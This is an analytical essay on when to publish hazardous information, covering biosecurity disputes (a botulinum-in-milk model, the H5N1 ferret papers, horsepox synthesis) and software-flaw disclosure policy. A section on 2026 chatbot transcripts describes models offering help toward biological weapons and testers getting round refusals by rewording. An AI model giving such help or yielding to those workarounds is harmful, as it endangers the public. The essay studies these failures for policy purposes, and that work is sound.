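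Alberts had a good answer to the charge that the paper revealed secret facts, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the paper was a road map, because a guide can be useful even if everything in it is already public. Wein and Liu had gathered scattered figures into one model and worked out which mattered most. That analysis was new, and it was also what made the paper useful to defenders.

No attack of the kind Wein and Liu modelled is known to have followed, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks were very unlikely in any case. Publication allowed other scientists to check the model. In 2010 Swiss and German researchers reported experiments showing that ordinary milk processing destroys far more of the toxin than Wein and Liu had assumed, so their estimate of casualties was probably much too high. The government's new advisory board on biosecurity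 first met two days after the paper appeared, and later faced a similar dispute over papers on H5N1 bird flu.

### The Streisand effect

Simonson's letter also made the paper more famous. Newspapers covered the dispute, and a government attempt to stop a paper on poisoned milk is a better story than the publication of a mathematical model. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued a photographer in 2003 over an aerial picture of the Californian coast that showed her house. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture six times, and two of those downloads were by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 400,000 people visited the site.

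Lewis and colleagues describe the same problem in biology. A public dispute over whether scientists should have released information spreads it further and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. It may also reward researchers who want notoriety or citations. They conclude that trying to impose secrecy late can backfire.

The effect is strongest for material that is already public, because curious people can go and find it. When researchers withhold an unpublished genetic sequence, the secrecy may attract interest, but it still keeps the sequence from those who want it. Leitenberg's essay is a borderline case. It criticises a published paper for giving away too much about weapons, but a note says the citation is withheld to avoid spreading the paper further. A reader may infer that the paper is worth finding. Fewer people would have noticed the paper if Leitenberg had not mentioned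 it, but that would have meant dropping the criticism.

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest that someone who notices a conversation moving towards a hazard might change the subject without explaining why. That works in a seminar. A government department or an AI company that did the same could avoid the Streisand effect, but outsiders would not know it had made a decision they could question.

### The chatbot transcripts of April 2026

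Scientists who test AI models gave The New York Times more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological weapons. Many worried that an article could guide attackers, but they also hoped publicity would push companies to make their products safer. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and described some of the conversations in outline. For several, it named the chatbot and the general subject, such as a threat to livestock, without printing the instructions.

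The newspaper held back more from other conversations. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a model, asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen in his conversation or give other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also would not name the chatbot, but because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker; the name would have helped an attacker much less. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered some of his conversations too dangerous to share.

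This left the central disagreement unresolved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats shared with the newspaper did not contain enough detail to cause harm. If Esvelt's judgement is sound, the companies were answering the weaker part of his evidence, because he kept back the more dangerous conversations. If it isn't, the missing conversations make his case look stronger than it is. The seven experts gave some evidence about the transcripts they saw. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic", and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. But readers could not check either opinion against the transcripts.

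The newspaper reduced the risk from details by leaving out the pathogen, but its article still carried the more general message that chatbots will help with biological weapons. That message resembles the kind of claim al-Zawahiri noticed. In the newspaper's defence, the claim was well known by then, and the heads of AI companies had been making it. The article's accounts of particular safeguards that had failed were newer, and may have been more useful to an attacker than much of what the newspaper left out. They were also what the companies most needed to hear. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

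Other writers then repeated the examples. *Bioweapon.AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, grouped the most alarming passages near its opening and left out the companies' replies and the sceptics' doubts that the newspaper had printed with them. By the formula, this added little risk, since readers of that forum had probably met the story already. But it made the evidence look more one-sided than it was.

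### AI models that gather scattered facts

Information that is already public can still take a lot of work to find. Early sceptics argued that chatbots gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". If Götting is right, a company that wants to show an answer is harmless would have to show that the user could have assembled the whole answer without the model, even if each sentence of it is somewhere online. This is why critics ask for a comparison group with internet access.

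One such comparison gave the sceptics some support. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to try laboratory tasks with either a mid-2025 model or the internet alone. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But models have improved since then, and the trial tested only novices' lab work. Several of the experts in both articles worried more that a model could help an experienced biologist plan an attack, which the trial did not test.

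But if an attacker's chatbot can find the obscure footnote, omitting it from a policy paper achieves little. The attacker would have found the fact anyway, so h in the formula is smaller. Withholding can still be useful because models refuse some questions, though testers have often found ways around the refusals. Models also can't run experiments, so they can't supply a result that its discoverers never published.

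An attacker also has to know what to ask. As searching gets easier, this becomes a larger share of the difficulty, and an expert who points to the right question gives away more of what the attacker lacked. Relman's experience suggests that even this obstacle may be weakening. He said the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If models routinely supply the important points without being asked, silence among human authors will protect less, and more will depend on what information the models contain and whether they withhold it. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, has proposed leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data. That would somewhat hinder legitimate research, and it would make scattered facts harder to gather again only for models that can't look the papers up online.

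## Deciding what to withhold

An author deciding whether to publish something has to weigh the marginal risk against the good publication would do. Lewis and colleagues suggest rules of thumb for scientists and policymakers, while Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers on what to say in a discussion group. Together they give an author six things to check: whether attackers would get the information anyway, how specific it is, whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, whether defenders can act on it, whether the decision can be undone, and whether a less detailed version would serve the same purpose.

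### Applying the six criteria

Withholding information achieves little if attackers already have it or will soon find it, but it is hard to judge how soon they will. People who hold a secret may assume that someone less responsible is about to reveal it. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that obvious ideas can take a long time to be discovered, noting that Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. They add that revealing the secret first doesn't stop the less responsible person from speaking later, and that the risks from the two disclosures may add up.

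Their list of topics that seem safe to discuss depends largely on how specific the information is. They are comfortable discussing a hypothetical respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects and spreads as easily as measles, as long as nobody speculates about the biology that would produce it. The list also includes the fact that the smallpox genome is online, the lists of organisms that governments developed as weapons in the twentieth century, and several notorious papers.

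The list also covers AI. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it safe to discuss how well language models explain the classic biological weapons, including the published methods for measuring this. They are warier of discussing whether models can think up new weapons. By this standard, sample sizes, control groups and scoring formulas for tests on well-known agents are safe to publish, and those are among the details that model reports have left out. But the list dates from May 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

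A detail can be dangerous without looking like an instruction. Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest part of a project may be a broadly useful technique, or the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Information can also make up for something an attacker lacks. For example, a finding that lets people manage without costly equipment would matter far more to a small group than to a rich state.

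Most such findings also help defenders, so Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing information in the way that most disadvantages attackers. They lean towards at least partial disclosure of the new botulinum toxin, but would want stronger reasons for publishing the mousepox result, because it would have given an attacker much more help towards a far worse outcome.

Disclosure helps defenders only if they can act on it. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect that defenders often can't, because biological weaknesses are so hard to repair, but they see a case for telling the few people who could develop a specific countermeasure.

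An author can publish withheld information later but can't take back a publication. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear, and Lewis and colleagues agree that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. That rule alone could justify withholding almost anything, but they add that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. A well-designed uplift study provides such information, so their argument for caution also supports publishing its results in some form.

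The last check is whether a less detailed version would be enough. Lewis and colleagues list several options between full publication and silence, such as verifying who gets access, not drawing attention to a possible misuse, and writing in jargon that only professionals understand. They admit these options have drawbacks and may not last. Jargon is probably the weakest protection now that chatbots can explain it.

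### What early release costs, and what it might buy

Bakerlee and Alexanian made one of the few attempts to put numbers on such a decision, using the example of a weapon design that becomes public ten years early. Their calculation, once corrected, gives an increase in total risk of 2.5% of its existing level. They put the increase at 2.5 percentage points, which would be right only if a catastrophe were already certain.

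Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years is 4%, and the design would become known in ten years if it were not released. The design accounts for 0.01 percentage points of risk in each of the 20 years after that, for a total of 0.2 points, or 5% of the overall risk. Releasing it today adds ten years of exposure, or 0.1 points, which raises the overall risk from 4% to 4.1%.

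The sum also leaves out any benefit. Bakerlee and Alexanian discuss benefits separately and expect them to be small, but including them in the calculation shows how large they would have to be to outweigh the risk. The table keeps the 4% baseline and uses invented figures for the effects of the defences.

| Choice | Years of exposure | Risk from the design (points) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
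| Say nothing | 20 | 0.20 | 4.00% |
| Publish the design; no new defences follow | 30 | 0.30 | 4.10% |
| Publish the design; defenders cut its danger by a third | 30 | 0.20 | 4.00% |
| Tell only the defenders, who do the same | 20 | 0.13 | 3.93% |
| Publish the design; governments respond by cutting all biological risk by 5% | 30 | 0.29 | 3.90% |
| Warn in general terms; governments respond in the same way | 20 | 0.19 | 3.80% |

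Publication does as much good as harm if it leads defenders to remove a third of the danger from this one design, or if it frightens governments into broader measures, such as cleaner indoor air, that reduce all biological risk by about 2.4%. Neither is obviously unachievable. The calculation also assumes that no hostile programme has already found the design. If one has, the ten years of silence are less safe than they look, and warning defenders is worth more.

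A general warning that reveals nothing about the design gives the best result in the table, but only if governments respond to it as they would to a specific one. Bakerlee and Alexanian think that decisions about priorities rarely depend on how a particular future threat would work. They base this on their own experience of setting priorities, mostly by studying past weapons programmes and published research. A legislator who doubts the whole subject may want more than a general warning before funding anything, in which case the general warning loses its advantage.

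### The unilateralist's curse

An author's judgement matters less when many other people hold the same information. Suppose 25 careful, well-meaning people each discover something that ought to stay secret, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all 25 keep it secret is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 72%.

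Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the problem its name. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The most optimistic person decides for everyone, so the bias towards action grows with the size of the group. If the true value of an action is one standard deviation of error below zero, a person deciding alone will mistakenly take it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them will is about 50%.

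The formula assumes that people err independently. Researchers who trained together and read the same journals will share many of their mistakes. If all 25 always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5%, so the real figure is probably between 5% and 72%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each person can require a larger apparent benefit before acting, because someone who finds release attractive when others don't has probably overestimated its value. In one version of the model, a person in a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least one standard deviation above zero. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote. In the example above, a vote would go wrong only if 13 of the 25 made the same mistake, which is almost impossible if their errors are independent.

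Bakerlee and Alexanian advise checking with other people, ideally senior members of the biosecurity community, before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon. This is sensible for someone who can't tell whether an idea is new or dangerous. But consulting people about a secret means telling them at least part of it, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information.

Deference can also prevent disclosures that would do good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, since most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, but outsiders can't easily vote on information that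 is kept secret from them.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a harmless paper needs the approval of all 25 independent reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 72% of the time. An informal custom of dropping a subject whenever any senior colleague is worried could therefore replace a bias towards release with an equally strong bias towards silence.

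Bostrom and colleagues sum up their third remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". A person who follows it keeps an independent opinion but acts on the group's. Outsiders see only the action, so they may take the silence of 25 experts as agreement even when some of the experts privately think the group is wrong.

### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin reached a similar result by a different method. The American government helped fund both projects. Fouchier submitted a paper to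 *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. Schneier (2011), in *Full Disclosure in Biology*, likened the dispute that followed to the long argument over publishing software flaws, but thought the stakes were much higher.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the government announced on 20 December 2011 that it had passed on the nonbinding recommendation and was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. The American board had no legal power to ban publication, although Crawford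 and colleagues later described this as a ban by the American and Dutch governments.

The board was attempting what the last criterion recommends, a less detailed version that serves the same purpose. Public health officials would learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals without attackers learning how. The plan depended on sharing the withheld details with flu specialists around the world and no one else.

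In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted versions of the two papers. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" in this case. No system existed for sharing the details securely across so many countries, and they did not think anyone could build one quickly. Some added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full disclosure on public health grounds, but wanted a safety review and a public explanation first. The group was not disinterested, since some members were directly involved in the research.

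Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarification.

The two sides had read the same revised manuscript but disagreed about what it contained. The majority thought it did not enable misuse in the near term, because the changes it described did not appear to make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between mammals. The minority thought the changes did appear to do this, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

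They also disagreed about whether defenders could use the information. The majority expected it to improve the monitoring of viruses in birds and people. The minority replied that existing monitoring could not detect such a virus in time, and that watching for mutations from a laboratory might distract people from more important ones in nature. The criteria show where the members disagreed, but they can't settle a factual dispute about the virus or the monitoring system.

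Participants also explained the reversal differently. In its official account, the board stressed the revised papers and new confidential information about how the virus was evolving. Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, saying that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the task. If he was right, the vote is weaker evidence that the details were safe, since some members may have chosen full publication because redaction was no longer an option.

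Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, made the harsher charge that the meeting's agenda was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. He wrote this in a letter to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had organised the meeting. The letter leaked, and CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre Osterholm directs, described it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He said that the technical experts worked in the same field as Fouchier and Kawaoka and had a stake in the result, that nobody involved in frontline monitoring spoke, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. The NIH rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), replying that some of his claims rested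 on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

In April the government accepted the board's advice. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, said in a statement quoted by *The Scientist* that the information had "clear value". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

Supporters of publication concluded that redaction could not work for this kind of research and that openness would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Osterholm concluded that the board had "kicked the can down the road" to the next manuscript. Lewis and colleagues see a dilemma, because publication helps people who might misuse the virus, while secrecy withholds knowledge that people need to track the virus in nature.

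The two sides on the board agreed that the United States needed a secure way to share sensitive results and better oversight of such research. The government adopted several policies in the following years. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that a 2013 framework required officials to review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. One condition for funding was that the virus could evolve naturally, since otherwise the research might create the only threat it could help to counter. Reviewing a project before it starts avoids much of the problem the board faced, because nobody has yet produced the information, but it doesn't settle what to do with unexpected dangerous results. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from December 2023, judged that the H5N1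 controversy "was never resolved".

### The horsepox paper

On 19 January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans, who had built a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine, had funded the work. Horsepox is not a significant disease in humans and may be extinct in nature. But it is related to smallpox, and the only known stocks of the smallpox virus are in two secure sites, in Russia and the United States. Critics feared that someone could recreate smallpox in a similar way.

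Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced four opposing opinions on the case in *PLOS Pathogens*. Volker Thiel, the academic editor who handled the paper, argued that it added little to what attackers could already learn. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, quoted the publisher's review committee, which had found that the paper "did not provide new information specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus". Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, similarly wrote that talented scientists did not need a blueprint to use published work. They also stressed that the work still required advanced training and facilities that few people have.

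Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that the paper had made it technically easier to produce smallpox and that the benefits did not justify this. Specialists who had studied the methods disagreed about how much easier it had become. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall expected such experiments to remain difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some kinds of attacker. But *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a later history, says that many molecular biologists could carry out the protocol.

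The defence that nothing was new is also hard to reconcile with the importance Noyce and Evans gave their result. They said it showed that "no viral pathogen is likely beyond the reach of synthetic biology". Even if every step had already been published, the demonstration that the steps worked together was new, and in Bostrom's terms it was an idea hazard.

Kevin Esvelt, who later withheld some of his conversations with chatbots, put more weight on this kind of danger in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018). He acknowledged that synthetic biologists already knew such viruses could be made, but thought most other people did not know until news articles about horsepox explained the possibilities. *Science* had reported on the horsepox work in July 2017, six months before *PLOS ONE* published the paper, so removing the methods from the paper could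 have protected the details but not the idea.

Critics also questioned the benefits. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. Noyce and Evans conceded that there was no simple answer to whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine, but argued more broadly that tools for building large viruses could lead to new vaccines and cancer treatments. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, saw the controversy as a chance to examine how hard it is to forecast a discovery's risks or benefits.

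Esvelt thought that the researchers could have obtained the benefits more safely by publishing evidence that the vaccine worked without revealing where the virus came from, or by demonstrating the technique on a virus of similar size with no deadly relative. The second suggestion would have withheld little. The first would have hidden something that other scientists would want to know when judging a vaccine, so it has the same drawback as a vague warning.

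In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the horsepox paper was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He would have had no public text to examine before the paper appeared.

The label fits only if other capable groups had considered the same work and decided against it, which a single published result can't show. Noyce and Evans also consulted more people than the lone optimist described by the curse would. They informed the WHO of their research interests, obtained their institution's approval, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

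Either the consultation worked and the paper was acceptable, or the researchers asked the wrong people, or they asked too late. Esvelt favours the explanation that they asked too late. He proposed that experts from several fields, without conflicts of interest, review such projects in confidence before the experiments begin, when they can still suggest a safer design. Advice to "consult others" is incomplete unless it specifies whom to ask and when.

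Esvelt also applied his caution to citations. He wrote that anyone with an internet connection could find the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions, and that certain Wikipedia articles summarised these and worse hazards. He said he had deliberately cited nothing for this. He argued that each citation of a public hazard does little harm, but together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find. A reader who doubts his account of Wikipedia has to search for the hazards to check it.

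The four opinions differed in their lessons. Noyce and Evans concluded that trying to stop a technology doesn't work, so governments should control its dangerous products and educate people about the risks. Thiel thought existing safety and security rules were sufficient. Inglesby wanted a new norm for experiments that increase the risk of a pandemic, with more transparency and stronger oversight. Esvelt concluded that scientists were discussing safety only after the fact.

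Attention had faded by January 2020, when Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that almost nobody seemed to notice. But the horsepox paper did prompt the American government and DNA manufacturers to consider stronger checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Counting only the harms of publication would miss this benefit, although it was slow to arrive. In June 2026, more than eight years after the paper appeared, the signatories of the open letter on DNA synthesis were still asking Congress to make such checks compulsory.

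## What computer security learned about publishing flaws

By the time the H5N1 papers reached the American biosecurity board in 2011, computer security specialists had been arguing for almost two decades about whether to publish the details of software flaws, which are mistakes that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. These details help both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. Specialists have tried several ways of handling this, and because they find thousands of flaws a year, they have been able to measure some of the results.

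### Quiet reports, vague announcements and full disclosure

Schneier, in *Securing Medical Research*, a 2012 article for virologists, described how the practice of publishing software flaws developed. In the early days of public computing, researchers who found a flaw quietly told the software's vendor. Vendors often ignored them, because customers didn't know about the flaw and nobody was pressing for a repair. Some researchers then began announcing that flaws existed, without giving details. Vendors threatened to sue them and told the press that the flaws were only theoretical.

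The researchers responded with full disclosure, which meant publishing all details of a flaw, sometimes including code that exploits it. Vendors could no longer deny a published flaw, and attackers could exploit it, so companies set up procedures for issuing repairs ("patches") quickly. Schneier considers full disclosure the main reason vendors now patch promptly. *A Note on Security Disclosures* (Martin, 2000), a magazine article from the period, similarly described vendors' record as "notoriously bad", but noted that a few outspoken professionals had begun to question full disclosure.

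The best-known attack on the practice came from Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center. By October 2001, five computer worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed people who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He pointed out that such instructions had been available for every flaw the worms used, and that some worms reused the published file names and code.

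Culp also argued that publishing how flaws worked didn't help defenders. Vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year, but few people had installed them. Administrators also didn't need to know how a flaw worked to install a patch. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor first, wait for a patch, and then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves.

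The copied code is good evidence that the people who wrote the worms used published material. It doesn't show how many worms there would have been without that material, and Culp conceded that skilled attackers would still write them. His evidence about unpatched machines concerns users, whereas full disclosure was largely meant to put pressure on vendors. About vendors, he mainly warned that they would find "other ways to protect their customers" if discussing flaws openly always led to attacks. The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

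### Deadlines, and what AI has done to them

Most researchers eventually settled on coordinated disclosure (formerly called responsible disclosure), in which they first tell those who can fix a flaw, then publish after a delay. By 2012, according to Schneier, vendors commonly got a month or two of notice before publication. This order is close to what Culp wanted, but researchers kept the option of publishing everything if the vendor did nothing. Schneier thought coordinated disclosure would fail without that threat, because vendors would go back to ignoring reports.

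A fixed deadline makes the threat to publish routine. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021, the team gave vendors up to 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a stricter rule on 13 November 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

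Silvanovich's reasons all concern AI. Language models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the delay, so secrecy protects users less than it did. The models also help attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives an idea of the speed. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

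Vendors objected that an immediate cut would expose flaws they could not yet repair. They also feared that companies would fix flaws with deadlines before more serious ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the limit in stages. Governments have set much shorter limits for flaws that attackers are already using. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, American federal agencies must repair the most critical of these in as little as three days.

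Flaws are also becoming harder to repair quietly. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), by Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, describes a case from the spring of 2026. Hyunwoo Kim found that the repair for a flaw in the Linux operating system was insufficient. Kim posted a better one in public but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered, expecting them to keep quiet for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its significance and published it.

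Faster discovery also has benefits. Microsoft patched a record 570 flaws in one month of 2026 and about 620 the next, which Schneier took as a sign that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. Finding these flaws helps defenders only because Microsoft can send repairs to its customers.

Soon after reporting a flaw, Project Zero also publishes a kind of vague warning, which gives the vendor, the product and the date of the report, but no technical details. Readers can't check the claim yet, but they know when they will be able to. The team's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions if publication would cause exceptional harm that a delay could prevent. Project Zero records these publicly and has granted five in 12 years. Warnings about AI and biological weapons rarely include a date for publishing the missing details, and some of those details would never be safe to publish.

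### Schneier's five points to virologists

Schneier wrote his 2012 article after the dispute over the H5N1 papers. He did not claim to know whether any particular biological result was dangerous, and offered five lessons about keeping research secret:

1. Security that depends on secrecy is fragile. Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the key secret, because they can change a key easily if it leaks.
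2. Leaving out technical details is poor protection. Once people know that a result exists, other researchers can reproduce it much more easily.
3. Technical difficulty protects a secret only for a while, since work that needs a leading laboratory today will be within a student's reach later.
4. Data on a networked computer is never entirely safe, so deleting a method from a paper doesn't remove it from the laboratory's files.
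5. National restrictions fail in an international field. American controls on cryptography research in the 1970s and early 1980s worked for a time, then moved some of the work to Europe and Asia.

The warning about omitted details matters most for AI companies. Schneier thought the problem was probably worse in virology than in computing, because the existence of a result "can provide much of the road map" to it. This is close to what Bostrom called an idea hazard. If Schneier is right, a company that announces a dangerous capability but withholds the details still reveals part of what it wants to keep secret.

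How much a paper gives away when it leaves out its method depends on how hard the method is to reproduce. Someone who hears about a software flaw can look for it at home on an ordinary computer, and can try thousands of times. Reproducing the H5N1 experiments required a specialised laboratory, ferrets and people who knew how to work with both. Leaving out a method therefore probably delays others for longer in biology than in computing. Schneier would reply that this delay is getting shorter, and AI models that give laboratory advice may shorten it further. But he doesn't show that a delay is worthless, and one of several years could be valuable if defenders use it.

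The lesson from cryptography is to rely on secrets that are easy to change, such as passwords. This is harder to apply to biology, which often has nothing equivalent to a key, because people can't change a weakness in the human body. Schneier acknowledged that a flaw in every person is more serious than one in every copy of Windows. He suggested that virologists might work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine was ready when a result came out, but admitted this would not be easy.

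### Swire's model

The legal scholar Peter Swire asked when the general lessons Schneier drew from computing should apply. Swire (2004), *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that cannot both be true everywhere: the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime poster's warning that "loose lips sink ships." Swire sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

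| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source: publish, so that others can find and repair mistakes | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, and try to reach defenders first |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep it secret |

Swire then explained why computing so often belongs in the open-source case. A hidden trap works well against the first soldier who walks into it, but badly against an attacker who can easily try again a thousand times, as hackers can with a firewall or a mass-market program. Hackers will soon learn what the defenders are hiding, so secrecy does little to protect them.

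How defenders are organised also matters. An army knows who its members are and can order them to improve a defence, so it can repair a weakness without announcing it. Software has many users, and nobody can order them to install a fix. Often the only way to reach them all is to announce the flaw publicly.

Biology shares features with both settings. An attack with a biological weapon is expensive to attempt and hard to repeat, which makes secrecy more useful than it is for software. But hospitals, laboratories and health agencies are spread across the world without a common chain of command, so a secret warning will not reach many of them. The H5N1 papers fell roughly into the information-sharing case, although the board's members disagreed about how much the papers would help attackers and defenders.

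A chatbot is more like mass-market software. Anyone with an account can try different wordings until one gets past its safeguards, so keeping their design secret probably gives only limited protection. The comparison is imperfect because the company running the chatbot can watch for repeated attempts and close the account, which the maker of software that runs on the user's own computer usually can't do.

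### Does disclosure make software safer?

The claim that disclosure puts pressure on vendors has some quantitative support. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from a security coordination centre and a public database, and found that disclosure multiplied the "instantaneous probability" of a patch by nearly two and a half. This is the chance that a vendor that hasn't yet released a patch will do so in the next short interval. If disclosure raised that chance from 1% to 2.5% a day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

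The data were observational, so the published flaws may have differed from the ones researchers kept private. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that Arora's team had released for flaws from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot can also mislead, for example if vendors hurry to fix the most dangerous flaws and researchers tend to report those privately. The finding that disclosure speeds up patching is plausible, but the figure of two and a half times deserves less confidence.

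Faster patches also don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone with flaws they had first disclosed to a limited group. They used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms, according to their article in LSE Business Review. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread further among the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham think full disclosure helped defenders install countermeasures faster, which made attackers give up.

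Publishing working attack code may be worse than publishing a description of the flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reported on a study of 473 exploited flaws. The study found that code published before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as urgent. This supports part of Culp's case without contradicting Arora's finding about disclosure in general.

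The most radical doubts came from the security researcher Eric Rescorla in 2004. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether researchers should look for flaws at all. If nobody else would have found a flaw, disclosing it creates attacks that would never have happened. Suppose that C<sub>pub</sub> is the cost of attacks after disclosure, C<sub>priv</sub> is the cost of attacks by a few people who find the flaw and keep it to themselves, and p is the chance that attackers will find it if the researcher stays silent. Disclosure then reduces the expected cost only if:

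p × (C<sub>priv</sub> + C<sub>pub</sub>) > C<sub>pub</sub>

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when p is above 80%. To estimate p, Rescorla studied how quickly people found the flaws in a given version of a program. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, discoveries should have become rarer as the software aged. He analysed 1,391 flaws from a public database and grouped those introduced between 1997 and 2000 by year. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. His most favourable estimate was that half of all flaws would be found in about two and a half years, but the data were also compatible with no decline.

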